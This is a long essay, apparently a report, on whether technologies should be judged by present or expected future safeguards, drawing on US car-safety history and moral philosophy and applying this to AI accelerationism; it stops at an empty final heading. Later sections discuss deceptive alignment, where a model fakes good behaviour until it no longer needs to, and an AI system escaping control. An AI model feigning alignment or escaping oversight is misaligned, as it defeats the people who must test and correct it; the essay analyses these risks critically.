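# Judging technologies by the safeguards they have or by the fixes they may get, and what follows for accelerationism

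## The question, and what it means for a mitigation to exist

How much harm a technology does depends partly on its safeguards, such as the safety devices that makers add, the laws on its use, and the habits of its users. Because these safeguards change, the same technology can do more harm than good in one decade but not in a later one, so anyone who judges it has to decide which safeguards to count. Some people count only those now in use. Others also count safeguards that do not yet exist, because they think people usually find remedies for the harms a new technology brings. This old disagreement is now part of the debate over how fast companies should develop artificial intelligence (AI).

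### The car at different dates

*Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015), a study for the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, counts 28,183 people who died in American cars and light trucks in 1960, over 662 billion miles of travel, or about 4.3 deaths per 100 million miles. By 2012 the rate had fallen 81 percent, to about 0.8.

In 1960 a buyer could order lap belts on some car models, but few people wore them. Catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases, were still years away. According to Crawford's *Progress happens because solutions create new problems to solve*, they were standard on new cars by 1975. Drunk driving was already a crime with fairly harsh penalties, but courts rarely applied them. Waller, in *Public Health’s Contribution to Motor Vehicle Injury Prevention*, recalls it as a "folk crime". Defendants asked for a jury trial, and jurors, many of whom drove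 after drinking themselves, almost always acquitted them.

Someone judging cars in 1980 would have found cleaner exhaust, and seat belts in most cars that about nine people in ten didn't wear. Crashes with an alcohol-impaired driver accounted for 48 percent of road deaths in 1982, according to the National Safety Council's *Alcohol-Impaired Driving*; by 2024 the share was 30 percent. *Motor-Vehicle Safety*, a review by the CDC, the US public health agency, lists tougher laws, stricter enforcement, a higher drinking age and a drop in alcohol consumption among the likely causes. Most of the improvement came before the mid-1990s, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Fatality Facts 2024*, and NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2024 Data* (2026) still reports 11,904 deaths in such crashes in 2024.

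The question "are cars good?" has different answers in 1960, in 1980 and today, though the basic invention is the same. The answer also depends on whether one counts deaths per mile or deaths per year. Based on CDC figures, about 38,000 Americans died in motor-vehicle crashes in 1960. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) estimates 36,640 deaths for 2025. Each mile driven has become far safer, but Americans drive so many more miles that yearly deaths have hardly changed.

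Safeguards brought about only part of the fall in deaths per mile. Kahane estimates that vehicle technology, including the wider use of belts, cut the risk of death by 56 percent between 1960 and 2012, and that everything else, including better roads, better medicine and laws against drunk driving, cut it by a further 57 percent. The second figure also includes the effect of the large generation born after the Second World War growing out of its most dangerous driving years, which shows that a technology can become less harmful without anyone fixing it.

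### Mitigations, and three ways to count them

A mitigation here is anything that reduces a technology's harm, whether a device, a practice, a law, an insurance rule or an institution. Crawford, who writes on the history of progress, attributes road safety to seat belts and air bags but also to driver education, licensing and moral campaigns against drunk driving. A mitigation need not change the technology itself. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, an essay on the risks of advanced AI, points out that people dealt with fire by changing building materials, writing fire codes and setting up ways to detect fires, not by making matches safe. As of 2014, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety.

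Three standards judge a technology by its effects but differ in which mitigations they count. The *present-mitigation standard* counts the mitigations now in use. The *future-mitigation standard* counts mitigations that could exist later. The *expected-mitigation standard* weighs each possible future mitigation by its probability, its date of arrival and the harm done before it arrives.

A little algebra makes the relation between them clear. Suppose a technology brings benefits worth B a year, and does harm worth H a year without a certain mitigation and h a year with it. The present-mitigation standard gives a yearly balance of B − H, and the future-mitigation standard gives B − h. Now suppose that the mitigation has a probability p of ever arriving, that it would arrive after T years, and that one is looking N years ahead, with T no greater than N. The average yearly balance is then

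B − H + p(1 − T/N)(H − h).

The term p(1 − T/N) is the share of the mitigation's benefit that we may count. The present-mitigation standard in effect sets this share at zero, and the future-mitigation standard sets it at one. In an invented example, a technology has benefits of 7 and harms of 10 without the mitigation or 4 with it. The balance is −3 under the present-mitigation standard and +3 under the future-mitigation standard. If the mitigation has an 80 percent chance (p) of arriving after 20 years (T), and we look 50 years ahead (N), the share is 0.48 and the balance is −0.12, so the technology does slightly more harm than good. If the mitigation would arrive after 10 years instead, with everything else unchanged, the balance is +0.84.

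The formula is crude. It treats harm as constant from year to year, but a spreading technology usually does more harm each year. It also lets later benefits make up for earlier deaths, which is a moral assumption. And it is useless for a harm so large that there are no later years in which to recover.

### The stages a mitigation passes through

To fill in T, we have to define when a mitigation has arrived. At least five definitions are possible, and the American seat belt met them at very different times.

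| Stage | What it means | The seat belt in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined | Someone has proposed it | Before 1956, some drivers were already fitting their own lap belts |
| Shown to work | Good evidence supports it | 1974–75, first statistical study with a large sample of people wearing lap-shoulder belts |
| Affordable | Most people can bear its price and its nuisance | Lap belts standard in new cars by the mid-1960s; a convenient lap-shoulder belt by 1974 |
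| Required | A law, an insurer or another authority demands it | 1968 for carmakers; December 1984 for the first state's drivers |
| In general use | Most of the people at risk have its protection | 14 percent of drivers in 1984; 86 percent of front-seat occupants in 2012 |

The stages need not come in this order. Federal rules required belts in new cars several years before that first large study. Earlier studies had estimated that lap belts cut deaths or serious injuries by anywhere from 35 to 78 percent, but researchers knew that careful drivers were more likely to wear belts, which made the belts look more effective than they were.

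A mitigation has to be convenient enough to use as well as affordable. When carmakers first added a separate shoulder strap, Kahane reports, only 15 to 25 percent of the people who fastened the lap belt also fastened the strap. A retractor that let the wearer lean forward but locked in a crash made the combined lap and shoulder belt tolerable.

A requirement can also fail to achieve its purpose, or fail to last. The 1968 rule required companies to install belts but did not require anyone to wear them. From September 1973, NHTSA required either automatic protection or an ignition interlock, which kept a car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. It dropped the interlock in October 1974 and settled for a warning of four to eight seconds. Belt use fell from 19 percent of drivers in 1976 to 11 percent in 1979. Belts had been in cars for years by the time their use jumped from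 14 percent in 1984 to 42 percent in 1987, as laws requiring people to wear them took effect in 29 states.

Mitigations that require no action from the user can avoid much of this. American carmakers put a tear-resistant windshield in all their cars from the 1966 model year, before NHTSA existed, and in Kahane's comparison the rate of serious facial cuts from windshields was 74 percent lower in the cars that had it. Even so, old cars without a new feature have to leave the road before nearly all cars have it. The Highway Loss Data Institute, which studies insurance data, found that a new safety feature typically takes decades to reach most vehicles. It projected that systems to prevent frontal crashes, on sale since 2000, would not be in 95 percent of registered vehicles until 2045 unless the government required them. A mandate starting with 2016 models would have sped up the spread of some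 features by six years at most.

A mitigation in general use still leaves some people out, and seat belts are used least by those who most need them. NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026) reports that 91.3 percent of observed front-seat occupants wore belts. Belts cut the risk of death in the front seat of a car by 45 percent, yet about 40 percent of the front-seat occupants who died in daytime crashes in 2024 were unbelted.

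Many quarrels over whether a problem "has a solution" come from confusing these stages. In 1980 an engineer could have said that a remedy for a large share of road deaths existed, since studies had shown that seat belts worked and most cars had them. A surgeon in an emergency ward could have replied, just as truthfully, that it did not, since hardly any of the patients had been wearing one. The engineer means "shown to work" and the surgeon means "in general use", so more crash data would not settle their disagreement. Crawford, who regards new problems as a normal part of progress, asks whether each one *can* be solved, and wants people to start on the answer at the first hint of trouble. That is a fair question, but a yes covers only the early stages of a mitigation, and most of the delay with seat belts came later.

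### Three decisions that call for a verdict

Which standard to use depends on what the judgment is for. The present-mitigation standard fits a decision about whether to release a technology now, because the people it first reaches will have today's mitigations. For example, a family that bought a car in 1960 got no protection from the belt laws of 1984. The standard misleads when a remedy is nearly certain and only months away, because a short delay might be better than either release or refusal. It can also mislead when people can learn to prevent a harm only by using the technology, because waiting would not bring the remedy any closer.

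Deciding how fast to develop a technology is different, because most of the people who eventually use it will do so later, with whatever mitigations they have by then. Someone who judged cars only by the safeguards of 1960 would have underestimated the value of developing them further. The future-mitigation standard errs the other way, because it ignores the people who die before the mitigations arrive. The expected-mitigation standard suits this decision best, but it is by far the hardest to apply, because the pace of development affects the quantities one has to estimate. Faster work may bring the remedy sooner, or it may bring only the harm sooner if the remedy depends on legislation.

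Judging a technology in retrospect requires no forecast, because the historian knows whether and when the mitigation came and can count the harm before and after it. By Kahane's count, vehicle safety technology saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012. The timing matters as much as the total, since it saved 115 lives in 1960 and 27,621 in 2012. Judging the whole history of the car by the safety of a present-day model would leave out the decades before cars became that safe. It would be a worse mistake to apply a favourable verdict on the past to a technology released today, because we don't know whether its mitigation will come, just as people in 1956 did not know that Americans would one day wear seat belts. A list of technologies still in use also omits those that people gave up because no remedy came.

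### Institutions, accelerationism and the case of AI

Whether a mitigation that has been shown to work comes into general use depends largely on the *institutional context*: the laws, regulators, liability rules, firms, incentives and public capacities that exist when people use a technology. This context varies between places and over time. In 2025, by NHTSA's estimate, Rhode Island had 0.47 road deaths per 100 million miles and New Mexico had 1.59, under the same federal vehicle standards. Roads, distances and the mix of drivers must explain much of that gap, so it doesn't measure the effect of institutions, but it does show that a national verdict on the car averages over very different situations. Seat belt laws give a narrower comparison. Belt use was 91.9 percent in states where police may stop a driver solely for not wearing a belt, and 88.7 percent in the others.

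In this report, *accelerationism* is the view that people should develop technology, especially AI, faster or with fewer restraints, not the older political theory of the same name. An accelerationist can admit that a technology does serious harm today and still favour speed by taking future mitigations into account. Many also make the *self-remedy claim*, that the harms themselves will cause people to produce the remedies.

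The choice of standard is pressing for AI because its abilities change within months, while laws and institutions take years to change. After seat belts were first offered as a factory option, it took 12 years for them to become a federal requirement, 28 for a state to require people to wear them, and 48 for use to reach 80 percent. AI developers release new models several times a year. Nielsen argues that defence against a new threat often needs a response from a whole society, and that such responses move "at the speed of institutional change, not technological change". Nielsen supports this with examples rather than measurements, and expresses considerable faith in human ingenuity so long as AI does not greatly speed up the discovery of new dangers. Crawford is more hopeful and notes that leading AI companies and outside testers examine new models before release, whereas early motorists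 drove cars with weak brakes and took no driving test.

Some of the delays in making cars safer need not recur with AI. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every user at once, without waiting for old machines to wear out. That helps only with mitigations inside the model, and only while the company controls it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can alter them. Nielsen cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt that spent a few hundred dollars training one such model further and made it far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus.

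## Ethical argument: when a fix that does not yet exist may be counted

People who want to release a technology before its safeguards are ready often say that someone could fix its faults later. Philosophers and economists were arguing about similar claims long before the AI debate. Moral philosophers disagree over whether people should take on a task that they won't do well even though they could. Economists have a test that a policy passes if its winners could compensate its losers, even if they never pay. Climate ethicists disagree over whether people may emit more carbon dioxide now because someone might remove it from the air later.

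### The professor who could but won't

In 1986 the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter published the case of Professor Procrastinate, a variation on one Holly Goldman described in 1978. Baker retells it in *Knowing Yourself—And Giving Up on Your Own Agency in the Process*. The professor is invited to review a friend's new book. The friend thinks clearly but writes murkily, and the professor could bring out contributions that other reviewers would miss. But if he accepts, he will keep putting the review off and never write it, which is the worst possible result. He is free to write it, since his procrastination is a vice and not a compulsion.

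*Actualists* say he should decline, because of what would actually happen if he accepted, while *possibilists* say he should accept, because accepting is part of the best course open to him. PhilPapers' *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* gives the general form of such cases: doing something well is best, not doing it is second best, doing it badly is worst, and the person would in fact do it badly. A technology can fit this pattern. Releasing it with a fix is best, not releasing it is second best, and releasing it without a fix is worst.

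Both answers face objections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) describes the main objection to possibilism, which is that the professor brings about the worst result if he follows it and accepts, and that it would still require him to accept however terrible that result was. Possibilism also conflicts with how sensible people manage their own weaknesses. Baker points out that someone who often overeats shouldn't keep junk food in the house, even if they are free to resist it. Possibilists reply that the professor has an unconditional duty to accept and write, and a conditional duty to decline if he won't write. That distinction is reasonable, but the conditional duty is the useful one for anyone who can foresee the failure.

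Actualists let people escape a duty by being the sort of person who would neglect it. In another of Baker's cases, Sarah could save everyone in a power plant by briefly holding down a lever, but there is a spider on it, and she would give up and run, and everyone would die. If she instead sounds the alarm and leaves at once, half will survive. Actualists have to say she should sound the alarm. Yet she can hardly justify letting half her co-workers die by saying that otherwise she would have let them all die. By the same reasoning, a company that could make a valuable product safe, but wouldn't bother to, could cite its own negligence as a reason for not offering the product at all.

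Baker concludes that each side refutes the other, because ordinary morality contains contradictory principles. Timmerman defends a hybrid view with a separate practical "ought" that allows for a person's failings, but admits that philosophers have not settled which view is correct.

Estlund's *Prime Justice* (2017) may offer the most helpful treatment for decisions about technology. The professor ought to accept and write, but given that he won't write, he ought to decline. The duty to decline disappears if he does accept and write, but his duty to accept and write remains even if he neglects it. On this view, people can oppose the release of a technology because its makers won't fix it, and still blame the makers for not fixing it.

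Jackson and Pargetter assumed that we know what the professor would do, but with a new technology we have only probabilities. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), a blog post, argues that having only probabilities undermines part of their account. They had held that the professor ought to decline and also ought to accept and write, and that he could still do everything he ought. His duty to decline depended on the fact that he wouldn't write, so if he accepted and wrote, he would have no such duty. But if his failure is only overwhelmingly likely, the reason for declining holds even if he accepts and writes, because it is still true that he was very unlikely to. According to the post, he ought to decline, not to accept and write, although it would be good if he did accept and deliver. By the same reasoning, a fix that turns up by luck doesn't prove that it was right to release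 the technology.

The future-mitigation standard resembles possibilism because, under both, a fix counts if people could supply it, whether or not they will. Actualism, once we allow for probabilities, is closer to the expected-mitigation standard. Actualism differs from the present-mitigation standard because an actualist who knew that a fix was coming would count it.

Even possibilism gives little support to someone who counts on a fix that other people must provide, because possibilists care about what a person can control. The professor can write his own review, but a carmaker in 1960 could not pass a law requiring drivers to wear seat belts. In an example from Estlund, a patient will die, though not painfully, unless a surgeon called Slice cuts out a tumour and a colleague called Patch stitches up the wound. If Slice cuts and nobody stitches, the patient will die in agony. Both doctors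 are going golfing whatever the other does. Slice is right not to cut, since Patch won't be there, and Patch has nothing to stitch. The patient dies needlessly, yet it is hard to say which doctor did wrong, and Estlund leaves the puzzle unsolved. A developer and a legislature can be in the same position if a product is safe only under a law that the legislature isn't going to pass. The fact that they could make the product safe together doesn't give the developer a reason to go first.

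### Winners who could pay

The economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed their test in 1939 as a way to recommend policies without comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, likened such comparisons to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. Economists can avoid them if a change benefits some people and hurts nobody, but few real changes are like that. Glick and Lozada note, for instance, that every court case has a loser.

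Under the Kaldor–Hicks test, a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers in full and still be better off. Kaldor's example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which helped people who bought bread and hurt landowners. Kaldor thought it enough that the bread buyers could have made up the landowners' loss. Whether anyone should actually pay the landowners was "a political question", as quoted in Feldman's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*.

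Econlib, an economics website, describes a dam that floods farmers' fields to provide electricity for nearby towns. The dam passes the test if the townspeople gain enough to pay for it, more than compensate the farmers and still be better off. The test doesn't require them to give the farmers anything, and in practice winners seldom compensate losers in full. Money the townspeople could have paid but didn't does nothing for a farmer whose fields are under water.

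One defence of the test is that economists should find out whether a change creates more than it destroys, and leave the sharing of the gains to politics. *Should Trade's 'Losers' be Compensated?* goes further and argues that the supposed losers from free trade are bearing a cost of taking part in a modern competitive economy. On its account, they haven't lost anything they were entitled to, so trade can be efficient and ethically acceptable without compensation. This argument works much better for a shopkeeper whose customers switch to a new technology than for a bystander who loses a leg to it, because people have a right to their own bodies but no right to keep their customers.

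Counting a future fix requires a stronger assumption than counting compensation that the winners could pay. When a change passes the Kaldor–Hicks test, the winners already have the means to compensate the losers. A fix that nobody has invented may turn out to be impossible, and even if it comes, it will not help the people the technology has already killed.

### Risks to people who haven't agreed

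Many plans for limiting global warming count on technologies that would remove carbon dioxide from the air later this century. In *Climate dreaming* (2017), Shue argues that it is wrong to cut emissions more slowly now in the hope that these technologies will work.

Shue compares this policy to a bet. Someone hands you a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers and offers you £750 if you hold it to a sleeping person's head, pull the trigger and it doesn't fire. The sleeper bears all the risk and can win nothing. Your possible gain is minor compared with the sleeper's possible loss, which you could never compensate for, and the sleeper hasn't agreed to the bet. You would probably win, but Shue still calls the bet outrageous. In the climate case, people today would save some effort and expense, while people in the future might face either a damaged climate or a shortage of food, because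 one favoured method of removing carbon would need vast areas of farmland. Shue thinks taking this gamble would be unjust even if everything turned out well.

Another of Shue's objections applies even if the technology is certain to work. A late fix can "buy time" only if the harm done in the meantime is reversible, and some of it would not be. Warm seawater can melt an ice sheet from below, and where the ground under the ice slopes downward inland, scientists know of nothing that would stop the melting once it starts. The loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet would raise the sea by about three metres over the coming centuries, and removing carbon afterwards would not undo that.

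These objections apply to some technologies more than to others. A pedestrian killed by a car in 1960 could no more be compensated than the sleeper could, but had probably benefited from cars too. The size of the benefit also matters. Shue criticizes people who can easily afford to cut their emissions, and repeats an earlier remark that "even in an emergency one pawns the jewellery before selling the blankets". This argument is much weaker against releasing a medicine early than against releasing a convenience early.

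The order of gains and harms can also differ. With carbon removal, people living now gain and later generations bear the risk. When a company releases a faulty product early, the first users and bystanders suffer the harm, and much of the gain may go to people who come later. The people at risk are already alive, so the company can ask for their consent. Users can give it fairly easily, but bystanders usually have no say.

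Shue also argues that we don't need to know the probability of a catastrophe before acting to prevent it, as long as we understand how it would happen, the conditions for it are building up, and prevention wouldn't cost too much. This rule could help where nobody can estimate the chance of a fix, a case the expected-mitigation standard handles badly. But people who disagree about the danger will often disagree about how much prevention is worth, so the rule may not settle their dispute.

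### A worked example

Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on what would happen without a release. Suppose a technology yields benefits worth 100 a year and does harm worth 130, so each year of use leaves people worse off by 30. A fix would cut the harm to 30 and turn the yearly loss into a gain of 70. We look 20 years ahead. If the fix is certain but takes T years, the total is

−30T + 70(20 − T) = 1400 − 100T.

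The total is positive if T is under 14. If T is 13, people lose 390 over the first 13 years and gain 490 over the last seven, for a total of +100. The Kaldor–Hicks objection applies here, since some people who lose in the early years won't live to share in the gain.

A positive total shows only that releasing the technology now is better than never releasing it. People could instead wait for the fix and then release it. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), a post on the same blog, discusses acts that are better than what a person would otherwise do but worse than something else the person could do. Releasing now can be an act of this kind. If the fix will arrive in year T whether or not anyone uses the technology, waiting gives 70(20 − T), or 1400 − 70T. With T at 10, releasing now gives 400 and waiting gives 700. Waiting is always better by 30T, because it avoids the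 years of net harm and loses none of the good ones.

Releasing now can therefore be the better choice only if it brings the fix sooner or makes it more likely. If it does not make the fix more likely, it must cut the time to the fix by more than 30 percent. For example, a fix that would take 10 years without release must take less than seven with it.

Now suppose that the fix will come either at year 5 or never, and that people can withdraw the technology at year 5 if there is no fix. Let p(release) be the chance that the fix comes if people release the technology now, and p(wait) the chance that it comes if they wait. Releasing now brings a loss of 150 over the first five years and a gain of 1050 over the next 15 if the fix arrives, so its expected value is −150 + 1050p(release). Waiting brings no loss or gain in the first five years and the same later gain if the fix arrives, so its expected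 value is 1050p(wait). Release has the higher expected value only if it raises the chance of a fix by more than 150/1050, or about 14 percentage points.

If nobody can withdraw the technology, failure to find the fix means 20 years of net harm, totaling −600. The expected value of release becomes 1500p(release) − 600. The value of waiting stays the same, because people who wait never release the technology without the fix.

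| | Release now | Wait until year 5 | Chance of a fix that release needs if p(wait) is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal possible | −150 + 1050p(release) | 1050p(wait) | More than 0.64 |
| Withdrawal impossible | 1500p(release) − 600 | 1050p(wait) | More than 0.75 |

Withdrawing a technology is often harder than it seems. A country can't easily give up the car after building its suburbs around it, and a developer can't take back an AI model's weights after publishing them. Economists have formal models of such irreversible choices, but even these simple examples show that irreversibility makes an early release harder to justify.

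If a technology currently does more harm than good, the case for releasing it now depends on release itself producing the fix. Showing that a fix is likely isn't enough. In the example, if the chance of a fix without release is above 6/7, waiting is better even if release would make the fix certain. Accelerationists who admit that a technology is harmful on balance today therefore need the self-remedy claim or something like it, and the effect must be large. They also have to show that release wouldn't make a fix less likely, which could happen if companies that profited from the unfixed product lobbied against a rule that would make it safer.

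Even if people can learn to fix a technology only by using it, they may not need to release it to everyone. Suppose only 5 percent of eventual users get it for the first five years, and benefits and harms shrink in proportion. The net loss during the trial is then 7.5 instead of 150, and the trial is better than waiting if it raises the chance of a fix by more than about 0.7 percentage points. A trial is a good way to discover mechanical faults or side effects. It is less likely to produce a fix that depends on public pressure, such as a new law, because few people will notice the harm.

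### When present effects are positive, and when waiting does harm

Someone in favour of early release may reject the example's starting point and say that the technology already does more good than harm, in which case they don't need the self-remedy claim. Suppose the harm without a fix is 90 a year instead of 130, so that people gain 10 a year from the start. If the chance of a fix is the same either way, releasing now is better than waiting five years by 50. It is still better if release lowers the chance of a fix by less than 1/18, or about 5.6 percentage points.

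Many arguments about future fixes may be about whether the present harm is closer to 90 or to 130. People who bought cars in 1960 evidently thought cars were worth having as they were, and a defender of those cars could have said so without predicting seat-belt laws. But buyers don't speak for the pedestrians they might hit. Even if the total is positive, the objections about consent and compensation still stand, and no one is excused from working on the fix, which would raise the yearly gain in this version of the example from 10 to 70.

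Delay can also lead to deaths. Slice and Patch harm nobody by going golfing, but the patient dies. Similarly, if a technology would save lives, some people will die while it is delayed, and they haven't agreed to the delay any more than the sleeper agreed to the bet. This weakens Shue's comparison, in which refusing the bet costs you £750 but nobody dies as a result.

The arithmetic, however, already includes the people harmed by waiting. The benefits of 100 a year include whatever the technology would do for them, and the harm of 130 outweighs those benefits. Pointing out that people die because of delay changes the result only if someone has left out or undervalued their lives. If a full count brought the benefits above 130, the present net effect would be positive and the case for release would no longer depend on a fix.

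The arithmetic also counts a death that the technology causes as no worse than a death that it would have prevented. Many people think that killing is worse than failing to save, and anyone who agrees will want more than a small positive total before releasing a dangerous technology. The difference matters less when the people at risk are the ones who stand to gain and have agreed to the risk, as when a dying patient volunteers for an untested drug. If the drug could harm only that patient, offering it before anyone has found a way to prevent its side effects doesn't impose a risk on people who have no say.

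## The accelerationist arguments that harms bring their own remedies

If a technology does more harm than good today, the case for releasing it now depends on whether its release helps produce a fix. Accelerationists have several reasons to think it does, some of them much older than the debate over AI.

In 1966 the physicist Alvin Weinberg, director of the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, popularized the phrase "technological fix". He argued that changing the behaviour of millions of people is slow and uncertain, so it is often quicker to change their equipment. If people insist on driving drunk, for example, engineers can build cars that protect them when they crash. Weinberg thought such fixes could buy time for social reform but not replace it, because they leave the causes of a problem in place.

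In *The Ultimate Resource* (1981), the economist Julian Simon gave a reason to expect that fixes would keep coming. He argued that when a raw material becomes scarce, its price rises, which encourages people to find more of it, use less of it or invent a substitute. He added that they often end up better off than if the shortage had never happened. Simon won a 1980 bet with the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals would be cheaper in 1990, after allowing for inflation. But his mechanism depends on prices, and not every harm has one. A copper shortage raises costs for everyone who uses copper, whereas the owner of a copper smelter pays nothing for the harm its smoke does unless a court or a law requires it.

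The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen took the idea much further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He wrote that there is "no material problem", whether caused by nature or technology, that "cannot be solved with more technology". His examples include vaccines against pandemics and the Green Revolution's higher crop yields against starvation.

A movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, had already formed online around similar ideas. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* traces its launch to a May 2022 tweet by "Beff Jezos", the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, who founded the company Extropic. That July, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They describe capitalism as a form of intelligence that moves resources to whoever uses them best, and they think society is too complex for regulators to steer. When a new technology appears,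 they would let the free market find uses for it. They say e/acc is about "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process".

They support this faith with a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which they take to mean that a population adapts faster when its members vary more in fitness. They argue that regulation reduces variety and so slows adaptation. But natural selection improves a population because its less fit members die or leave fewer offspring, which is no remedy for those members. It also requires some members to survive. When a badly run firm fails, other firms can learn from it, but there is only one climate. And since the authors have no particular allegiance to biological life, the adaptation they trust in might not be good for humans.

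Accelerationist texts on this subject usually treat five arguments as one: that harm creates demand for a remedy, that only wide use reveals faults, that richer societies spend more on safety, that more capable technology will provide the remedy, and that delay leads to deaths. Each argument needs its own premises, and evidence for one may not support the others.

### Harm creates demand for a remedy

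When a technology hurts people, they notice and want the harm to stop. They can buy from someone else, sue, or vote for stricter laws, so inventors, firms and politicians stand to gain by providing a remedy. Accelerationists conclude that if a remedy is possible, someone will provide it. Andreessen stresses that a seller whose customers stay away has to improve or leave the market. Nielsen calls the result *market-supplied safety*, meaning safety that firms provide because their customers notice and punish its absence.

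The argument that harms bring their own remedies works well for a toaster that catches fire in its owner's kitchen, but less well when a harm takes decades to appear, when nobody can tell which product caused it, or when the victims aren't customers.

Inventors may also have too little to gain from developing remedies. Andreessen cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 percent of the value it creates, and takes this to show that innovation mostly benefits the rest of society. The estimate presumably applies to protective inventions too. If a remedy would prevent $100 million of harm and its inventor can expect to keep $2 million, no investor looking for a profit will spend $3 million developing it.

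In *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin (2023), who founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, accepts much of the optimism. He agrees that version N of a civilization's technology often causes a problem that version N+1 fixes, but notes that this "does not happen automatically". The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which restricted the chemicals destroying it. Solar panels became cheap after decades of public concern about the climate motivated engineers and persuaded companies and governments to pay for research.

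Buterin's account of air pollution also shows how long demand can take to work. London's air was even dirtier in the late nineteenth century than during the Great Smog of 1952, but people accepted it as normal, and generations breathed dirty air before it improved. In China, Buterin saw heavy smog in 2014, but by 2020 he often found the air as clean as in many Western cities.

A defender of the argument could reasonably answer that treaties and public campaigns are forms of demand too. But if remedies come from treaties, regulation and public research as well as from markets, someone who relies on those remedies can't also treat such public measures as obstacles to progress.

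### Whether confidence in a remedy weakens the pressure for it

Believing that harms get fixed could make people less likely to fix them. The demand argument relies on people complaining, suing or voting for stricter laws, and fewer of them will do so if they excuse a harm because they expect a remedy.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the chance of getting a remedy is 0.2 + 0.7e, where e is the effort people put into getting it, from 0 to 1. At full effort the chance is 90 percent. Now suppose people relax as they grow more confident, so that e = 1 − 0.5q, where q is the chance they assign to getting a remedy. If everyone believes the 90 percent figure, effort falls to 0.55 and the real chance falls to about 59 percent. A forecast of about 67 percent is the only one that stays accurate once everyone believes it.

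Confidence that a problem can be solved may make engineers work harder on it rather than relax, as it probably did for some of those who developed solar panels. The effect depends largely on whether people are confident in their own work or in somebody else's. A company that expects to fix a fault and hires people to do so has not weakened the pressure to fix it. Someone who opposes complaints, lawsuits and new rules because they believe problems always get solved can weaken that pressure, since these are some of the ways in which problems get solved.

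Some campaigning over AI seems to be of the second kind. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash* (Johnston, 2026) describes a wave of online attacks on former AI company employees, organizations and public figures who warn about AI, often alongside claims that AI is best left unregulated. Johnston, a critic of this campaign, says that industry insiders and political groups helped to spread it and that it influenced several politicians and the White House. He also accepts that well-funded groups promote warnings about AI and deserve scepticism too. If the attacks discourage people from reporting harms, accelerationists will have less reason to expect remedies.

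### Only wide use reveals faults

The fullest recent version of this argument is Matthew Barnett's *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on January 26, 2026. Barnett argues that some faults appear only when ordinary people use a technology in ordinary conditions. Developers can then see what went wrong and correct it in later versions. Abstract thought and narrow laboratory tests can seldom replace this process, so halting development would mostly interrupt what makes a technology safe.

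Barnett's examples are planes, cars, electrical systems, elevators and anaesthesia. He thinks AI is following the same path, because over several years language models have become better at doing what users want and following safety guidelines. He sees no evidence of deceptive alignment, in which models only pretend to behave well until they no longer need to.

The argument that harms bring their own remedies is strong for faults that are frequent, visible and survivable, but weak for deceptive alignment, because a model that was only pretending to be aligned would build up the same record of good behaviour as one that was. This doesn't show that any model is pretending, but more ordinary use can't show whether one is, so people need tests designed to detect it.

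Learning from use is a reason to release a technology, but not necessarily to speed up its development. The commenter titotal agreed with Barnett that people adapt to technologies as they spread, but pointed out that adapting is harder when change is very quick. If finding and correcting each version's faults takes a year and a new version comes out every three months, about four versions will have uncorrected faults at any time, compared with one if a new version comes out each year. Barnett shows why a complete halt would prevent some learning, but not why faster development would produce more.

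Smog, acid rain and the thinning of the ozone layer went on for years while people worked on them, but if version N kills everyone, nobody is left to learn from the failure and build version N+1. This is why Buterin himself makes an exception for AI. He thinks even a severe pandemic or nuclear war would leave some survivors to rebuild, while a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, might leave none.

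One answer is that an AI system might fail badly and still be stoppable. If extra computing power brings diminishing gains in ability, a system that escaped control would be only somewhat more capable than the systems still under control. People could use the last version they trusted, even if it was two versions older, to deal with the escaped one, and they would have most of the world's computers to run it on. This depends on how ability grows with computing power and on whether people notice the escape in time.

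### What the record of past technologies can prove

Lists like Barnett's support a general rule that technologies tend to turn out well and their faults get fixed. Critics of the rule say that "technology" is too varied a category to help anyone predict whether the next invention will be good, since it includes ploughs, hair clips, glucose monitors and computer viruses. AI is a technology, but it might also belong with weapons, or with the arrival of a more intelligent species, and forecasts based on those categories would be much gloomier. The critics would rather reason about what AI systems can do than about which category they belong to.

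Defenders answer that an imperfect rule can still be useful. "Lying is bad" has exceptions, but it makes people look for good evidence before deciding that a particular lie is justified. Defenders also think that many people are biased against new technologies, while happily using those that were new ten years ago, and that a favourable starting point corrects for this. They add that a broad class contains more examples, and that nobody can yet say which narrow class advanced AI belongs to.

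Even thousands of successful household products provide little evidence about the chance of a rare, enormous failure in a new kind of machine. Someone who gives AI a 90 percent chance of creating great abundance and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe agrees with the general rule about the likely result, but may still, without contradiction, think the danger is too high and want to slow down.

The examples also come from technologies that people made safe enough to keep, such as planes and elevators. Chemical weapons are usually missing, though they are technology too, and restricting them did more good than any other response. No such list could include a technology that had killed everyone, because nobody would be left to write it. Humanity's survival of every invention so far is therefore weaker evidence about the next one than it seems.

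### Richer societies buy more safety

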